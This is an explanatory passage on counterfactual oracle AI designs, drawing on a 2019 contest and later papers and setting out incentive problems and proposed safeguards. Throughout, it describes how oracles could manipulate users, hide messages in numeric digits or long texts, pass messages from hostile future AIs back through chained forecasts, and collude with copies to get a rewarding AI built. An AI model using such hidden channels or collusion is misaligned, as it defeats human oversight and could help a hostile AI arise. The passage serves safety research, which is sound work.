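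Hubinger agreed that this was a good point and tried a different loss. The grader takes the loss on each question and subtracts the average loss on the other erased questions in the same nest. If three questions have losses of 9, 6 and 3, the adjusted losses are 4.5, 0 and −4.5. These add up to zero even if the copies manipulate people into being perfectly predictable, so the copies gain nothing as a group. But with ten sub-questions at ε = 1%, there is a 90% chance that none of them is erased along with the main question, which leaves the grader nothing to subtract.

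Hubinger himself found a deeper fault. The amount subtracted doesn't depend on the answer being scored, so gradient descent ignores it, and the oracle would learn the same thing without it. This kind of training therefore doesn't favor a system that optimizes for one question over a system that optimizes for all of them. Hubinger concluded that the proposal works only if people can directly produce an oracle whose objective is the loss they specify, which nobody knew how to do. Wei Dai thought the point about gradient descent deserved its own post.

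Christiano had meanwhile come to think that he and Wei Dai were arguing about the wrong thing. A trained system may still manipulate people even if manipulation earns no reward. He wanted to ask which systems training would select, and by default he assumed it would select whichever one had best predicted the data so far. He also doubted that erasures were necessary, since ordinary training on all the data settles on self-consistent answers, and he asked why that would be bad. The startup example gives one reason, because the startup's chance of success could be 0.1 or 0.9 depending on the announcement. Christiano ended by asking whether they disagreed about any particular claim, and Wei Dai did not reply. Armstrong later awarded $50 each to Hubinger for the idea and Christiano for the critique.

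## Which useful questions bring back the danger that erasure was meant to remove?

Erasure removes the oracle's own motive to manipulate, but an accurate answer can still be dangerous if what it predicts is dangerous. When Alice asks for the report that a committee will finish next year, the oracle predicts whatever text the grader will find. If a hostile AI has taken over the committee's computers by then, the accurate prediction is a text written by that AI, which Alice would read a year early, perhaps before the AI exists.

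### Texts by hostile authors

When Wei Dai proposed predicting forum posts, a participant in the *Contest* immediately asked what would happen if another AI had written some of them to manipulate people. This problem affects every question whose answer is a long text from the future, such as a newspaper article, a research paper or a message to a past self. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a study of how to use AI systems that only predict, argues that even a weak model's best guess at what a hostile superintelligence would write could do harm.

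Suppose there is a 1% chance that a hostile AI will write the report in the unread world. If a random device draws one report from the oracle's probabilities, Alice has a 1% chance of reading a hostile one. If she draws ten to see how divided the committee is, the chance that at least one is hostile rises to 9.6%, and if she draws a hundred, it rises to 63%. The risk doesn't grow this way if the oracle can already predict with certainty whether such an AI will arise and only Alice is unsure, because then either all the draws are hostile or none are.

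*Conditioning Predictive Models* concludes that this use of predictors is safe only if the future was going to be safe anyway. It also shows how an ambitious question can increase the danger. Suppose human researchers have a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving a famous problem this year, and a hostile AI has a 1 in 1,000 chance of publishing a convincing fake solution. If Alice asks for this year's best paper on the problem, the risk of a hostile text is about 0.1%. If she instead asks what the solution will say, and the grader scores the answer only when a solution appears, there is a 91% chance that a scored solution comes from the hostile AI.

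Wei Dai replied in the contest by suggesting predicting a more secure source, such as a private forum inside one research team. This makes it harder for an outsider to post, but Alice loses the work of everyone outside the team. The approach also fails if the hostile AI can persuade the team's members to write what it wants. *Conditioning Predictive Models* raises the same objection to filtering AI-written text out of training data.

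A shorter horizon helps more reliably. If the risk is 1% a year, a forecast of next week's posts carries a risk of about 0.02%. But a week is too short for the report on the dam, and chaining forecasts to cover ten years brings back ten years of risk. *Conditioning Predictive Models* suggests running many short forecasts side by side instead, but this suits only work that people can divide into independent parts.

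Bengio and colleagues would represent most documents in the training data as "someone claimed x", along with the source and date, and keep plain statements for measurements, proofs and hypotheses. Alice would then ask how likely the dam is to leak, and the system would treat a hostile report saying the dam won't leak only as evidence about the report's author. This protects her when she wants a fact, but not when she wants the report itself. Bengio and colleagues also give requirements for the labelling step but no finished algorithm.

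### Messages passed back through overlapping forecasts

The contestant cousin_it, who had proposed asking for a message from your future self, soon found that such messages could carry information from much further in the future than a single forecast covers. Suppose each oracle predicts a week ahead. On Monday Alice asks what message she will write the following Monday. If that answer is erased, on Sunday she reads another oracle's prediction of a message from the Sunday after. That message can influence what she writes the next day, and therefore what the first oracle predicts. With enough overlapping forecasts, a hostile AI decades in the future could send a message to the present that helps people build it sooner.

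A simple worst case shows how the risk accumulates. Let h be the chance that a hostile AI arises within one forecast's horizon, and let p be the chance that an answer carries a hostile message. Suppose each horizon contains one later answer, and that a hostile message always succeeds in getting itself repeated if people read it. Then

p = h + (1 − h)(1 − ε) · p, which gives p = h / (h + ε − hε)

If h is 0.01% a week and ε is 1%, p is about 1%, which is a hundred times the risk of a single forecast. If ε is 0.1%, p is about 9%. Erasures interrupt the chain, so when they are rarer, messages can come from further along it.

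cousin_it first argued in a contest entry that high-bandwidth oracles, the ones that give long answers, shouldn't be used at all. Another participant objected that such an oracle might still be the best option in some circumstances. After more discussion, cousin_it settled on the remedy mentioned earlier, in which people stop using oracles for N days whenever an answer about the next N days is erased. No later oracle message can then appear in the period that the first oracle predicts. At other times people may use oracles as often as they like.

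The remedy makes the oracle unavailable much of the time for anyone who asks a lot of questions. With 10,000 questions a year and ε at 1%, an erasure happens every 3.7 days of use on average. If Alice paused for a week after each one, she would have a working oracle only a third of the time, and year-long forecasts would require a year's pause after every few days of use. She could lower ε to 0.01% and lose only about one week a year, but then the grader would receive only about one answer a year. The remedy also doesn't protect against a hostile AI that arises within the N days.

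Wei Dai pointed out that the hostile AI has to be willing to act for the benefit of a world it isn't in. The answer was erased in its own world, so the message helps it only in the world where Alice reads the prediction. Philosophers call a similar problem counterfactual mugging. Someone who has lost a coin toss must decide whether to pay, knowing that a reliable predictor would have rewarded their willingness to pay if they had won. An AI that cares only about consequences in its own world would have no reason to write the message, although its ordinary propaganda might still mislead Alice.

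In *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest*, Armstrong awarded cousin_it $150 for the discovery. He analysed the chain and found no clean solution. One partial remedy is for everyone to agree on a date that no forecast may cover, so that messages can't cross it. Another is to count an answer as erased only if every oracle answer published within its horizon is erased too. Armstrong also argued that a chain can bring forward a hostile AI that was going to arise anyway, but can't create one. He later qualified this, because oracles that cooperate with each other might create one directly.

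### When a hostile party will control the grader

Armstrong's analysis also describes a hostile AI that rewards the oracle instead of writing the predicted text. Suppose the oracle forecasts a share price two days ahead, and a hostile AI takes over after one day. The AI can read the hidden forecast and set the price to match, or change the oracle's score. It does this only if the forecast contains a message that would have led human readers to build the AI sooner. An oracle that foresees this has a reason to include the message, even though no human will read it in the world where the oracle gets the reward.

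Wei Dai lists the general problem in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, where the hostile party could be an unfriendly government as well as an AI. The problem arises if the oracle expects somebody else to control its grader when the reward is due. The oracle doesn't have to attack the grader itself, unlike in the earlier discussion of answers that exploit one.

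Numerical answers can also carry hidden messages, in digits that hardly affect the score. In the earlier share-price example, the honest forecast of 80 has an expected score of −600. Changing it to 80.000317 lowers that score by about 0.0000001 of a point. If the hostile party would raise the score to zero, the change is worthwhile once the chance of a takeover exceeds about one in six billion. Alice can have a machine round every forecast to a whole number before anyone reads or grades it. The smallest change then lowers the expected score by a full point, so the chance of a takeover must exceed about one in 600, and a price between 0 and 200 carries fewer than eight bits. Rounding can't remove messages hidden in a report or a proof.

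Ending episodes quickly gives the hostile party less time to take control. For longer questions, Armstrong suggests discounting later rewards steeply and cancelling the whole reward if people shut the oracle down. Suppose the oracle makes a forecast for each week of the year, and each week's score counts half as much as the last. A hostile AI that takes over after ten weeks controls only 0.1% of the total reward, so even a 0.1% risk of a shutdown outweighs what it can offer the oracle. But the forecast for week 26 then counts for so little that training would hardly improve it.

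None of these measures addresses another possibility on Wei Dai's list, that the oracle comes to believe it is in a simulation whose operators will change its reward. *Conditioning Predictive Models* also raises this concern, because a hostile future AI might run many such simulations to influence predictions made today.

### Several oracles with separate draws

Oracles with separate draws can learn from the effects of one another's answers. This requires no hostile party and affects ordinary forecasts of prices, elections and bank failures. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* gives the example of OpenAI and DeepMind each asking its own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices.

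The company that earns 6 when nobody hears a forecast, and 4.2 + 0.6 times the forecast when people hear one, shows the effect. Suppose that two oracles have separate draws at ε = 1%, and that both give the answer a. When the first answer is erased, people usually hear the second, so the best answer satisfies

a = 0.99 · (4.2 + 0.6a) + 0.01 · 6

This gives 10.4, close to the self-consistent forecast of 10.5 and far from the 6 that Alice wanted to know. Neither oracle has tried to influence anything. Heitzig's startup would fare worse. If both oracles started at its baseline of 0.4 and kept adjusting to each other's published answers, those answers would fall to about 0.1, and the company would probably fail.

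A shared draw, which erases both answers together, solves this if the owners can agree on one. They could in principle keep separate draws and grade only the questions where both answers are erased, but at ε = 1% that happens once in 10,000 questions, leaving one grade a year instead of a hundred. However, a shared draw makes each erasure more harmful, because if every town's flood warning is erased at once, no town can rely on its neighbour's.

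The same leak can occur within a single organisation. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* notes that people who lose an answer will probably rephrase the question or split it into parts, so the rule against asking again must also cover related questions. If the oracle's forecast of a company's share price is erased but Alice reads its forecast of the company's profits, she recovers much of what the erasure was supposed to hide.

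*Conditioning Predictive Models* suggests that hiding one predictor's answers may not be enough, because other predictors may anticipate what it would have said. The paper recommends asking instead about worlds with no powerful AI. Erasing answers cannot produce such a world, so nobody could score the prediction. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* points out that a world without AI might still yield useful safety research but would be a poor source of advice on when to deploy AI.

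### Copies that cooperate

Two oracles running the same program could also cooperate without communicating, because each can reason that the other will make the same decision. Each hides in its answer a design for an AI that will give the other oracle full marks. If the first oracle's answer is erased and people read the second's, they may build the AI, which then rewards the first oracle. In the share-price example at ε = 1%, each oracle's expected reward is −6 if both are honest. If the scheme always works, cooperation raises this to about −0.06, because an answer is graded normally only when both answers are erased.

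An oracle that considers only what its own answer causes has no reason to start such a deal, since its message can help only the other oracle. But Armstrong showed that it could still be drawn into one. If the second oracle is committed to including the design, and the resulting AI will reward the first only if it also includes the design, then the first gains by doing so. So if somebody else runs an oracle that doesn't reason in this limited way, Alice isn't safe just because hers does.

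Armstrong proposed an oracle that first works out what the world would be like if it and all its copies gave a harmless default answer, then chooses the best response to that world. Such an oracle ignores every offer of this kind. It also misjudges what other oracles will do, which makes its forecasts less accurate, and Armstrong warned that it would have an incentive to design a successor that reasons differently.

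A simpler obstacle is to use the same random draw to decide whether both oracles' answers are erased. When one answer is erased, nobody reads the other, so the AI that was supposed to provide the reward is never built. A shared draw doesn't protect against oracles that Alice doesn't know about. Keeping answers short makes it harder for an oracle to pass on a design for that AI, though a long series of short answers could add up to one.

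### Does training produce an oracle that cares about one episode?

Most of the remedies so far assume that the oracle maximizes only its reward in the current episode. If it also maximizes reward in later episodes, it can steer Alice towards easier questions while giving up very little reward now. Suppose it forecasts 85 instead of 80 because this will persuade Alice to ask about steadier shares in future. This adds 25 to the expected squared error if the answer is graded, or 0.25 on average at ε = 1%. If the new shares have a variance of 500 instead of 600, the oracle's average penalty falls by 1 for every later question.

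In the 2019 discussion of Wei Dai's post, a participant called Ofer described a learning method that would produce this kind of system. The method keeps the network's settings after each success and replaces them with random ones after each failure. Suppose honest systems succeed in 90% of episodes, and manipulative ones succeed in 99% because they make later questions easier. Honest systems then last 10 episodes on average, and manipulative ones last 100. If the resets produce both equally often, a manipulative system will be in use 91% of the time, even though the method uses only the current episode's result.

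Wei Dai replied that gradient descent seems to work differently. If an answer loses a point today and makes tomorrow's question ten points easier, today's update makes that answer less likely. By tomorrow's update the easier question is already fixed, so only tomorrow's answer is reinforced. Ofer agreed, and later added a note to the original comment saying that the argument didn't seem to apply to common practical algorithms. Ofer still thought it applied to evolutionary algorithms, which keep whole systems that do well. Another participant said that most algorithms in use are known to converge, at least roughly, to maximising reward within each episode.

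Hubinger was less reassured, because training might more easily produce a system that cares about the future, even if nothing rewards it for looking ahead. He called this problem "non-myopia". Wei Dai thought gradient descent would keep adjusting such a system until it stopped looking ahead. Hubinger answered that in reinforcement learning, the discount on future rewards applies only between steps of the same episode, so a system trained in the real world, where one episode affects the next, might naturally care about what happens after its episode ends.

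*Underspecification of Oracle AI*, which Hubinger mentored, left the question open four years later. It considers an oracle trained on historical data in which no answer influenced an outcome, so many goals fit the data equally well. An oracle that maximises its total accuracy would have an incentive to get people to ask many easy questions quickly, while one that minimises its total error would have an incentive to get them to stop asking. Its authors think that optimising for a single episode is a plausible default, but they know of no way to guarantee it or test for it. They see some hope in simplicity, because any oracle has to estimate probabilities, and reporting those estimates directly takes less computation than working out which report would score best.

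The post also describes an oracle whose goal is to make its earlier forecasts come true. During training it looks the same as an honest one because it cannot affect the outcomes. In use, suppose it has forecast a share price of 80, and that forecast has been erased but not yet graded. If Alice then asks about a related company, the oracle could slant its answer to push the first share price towards 80. Armstrong's contest rules prevent this by allowing no further questions until an episode ends, but Alice then faces the same week-long pauses as under cousin_it's remedy. She could avoid the pauses by running several oracles, but that would bring back the problems of separate draws and cooperating copies.

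### Reading less of a dangerous answer

One contestant accepted that some predicted messages would be hostile and tried to limit their influence. The idea comes from differential privacy, a method for answering questions about a database without revealing any individual's record. In the contestant's example, a machine draws 100 predicted messages, ten of them written by hostile AIs. Nobody reads the messages. The machine answers a question about the whole set and adds random noise, so that replacing one message changes the probability of any answer by at most about 1%. Replacing all ten hostile messages then changes it by at most about 10%, since 1.01¹⁰ ≈ 1.10.

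The contestant suggested having a simple text-reading program count how many of the messages sound panicked. With protection this strong, the typical noise would be about 140 messages, more than the number in the set. If Alice instead lets the hostile authors together double the probability of an answer, which the contestant counted as one bit of influence, the noise is about 20 percentage points when 10% of the messages are hostile and 2 points when 1% are. Drawing more messages doesn't improve this trade-off, because the number of hostile ones grows in proportion.

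Wei Dai objected that the method would rule out many of the most desirable uses, including all of Wei Dai's own entries. The contestant agreed that anyone trying to read the messages through this much noise would see only scrambled text. The contestant also proposed asking for future share prices and calculating a trading policy that would stay profitable even if some of the prices were fake, but noted that whoever assumed the fewest fakes would outcompete the other traders.

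The method would still suit a question with a short answer. Alice could ask what share of 100 predicted reports recommend building the dam. If the true figure is 60% and one report in a hundred is hostile, she would typically get an answer between 58% and 62%. She would learn which way the committee leaned, but not why.
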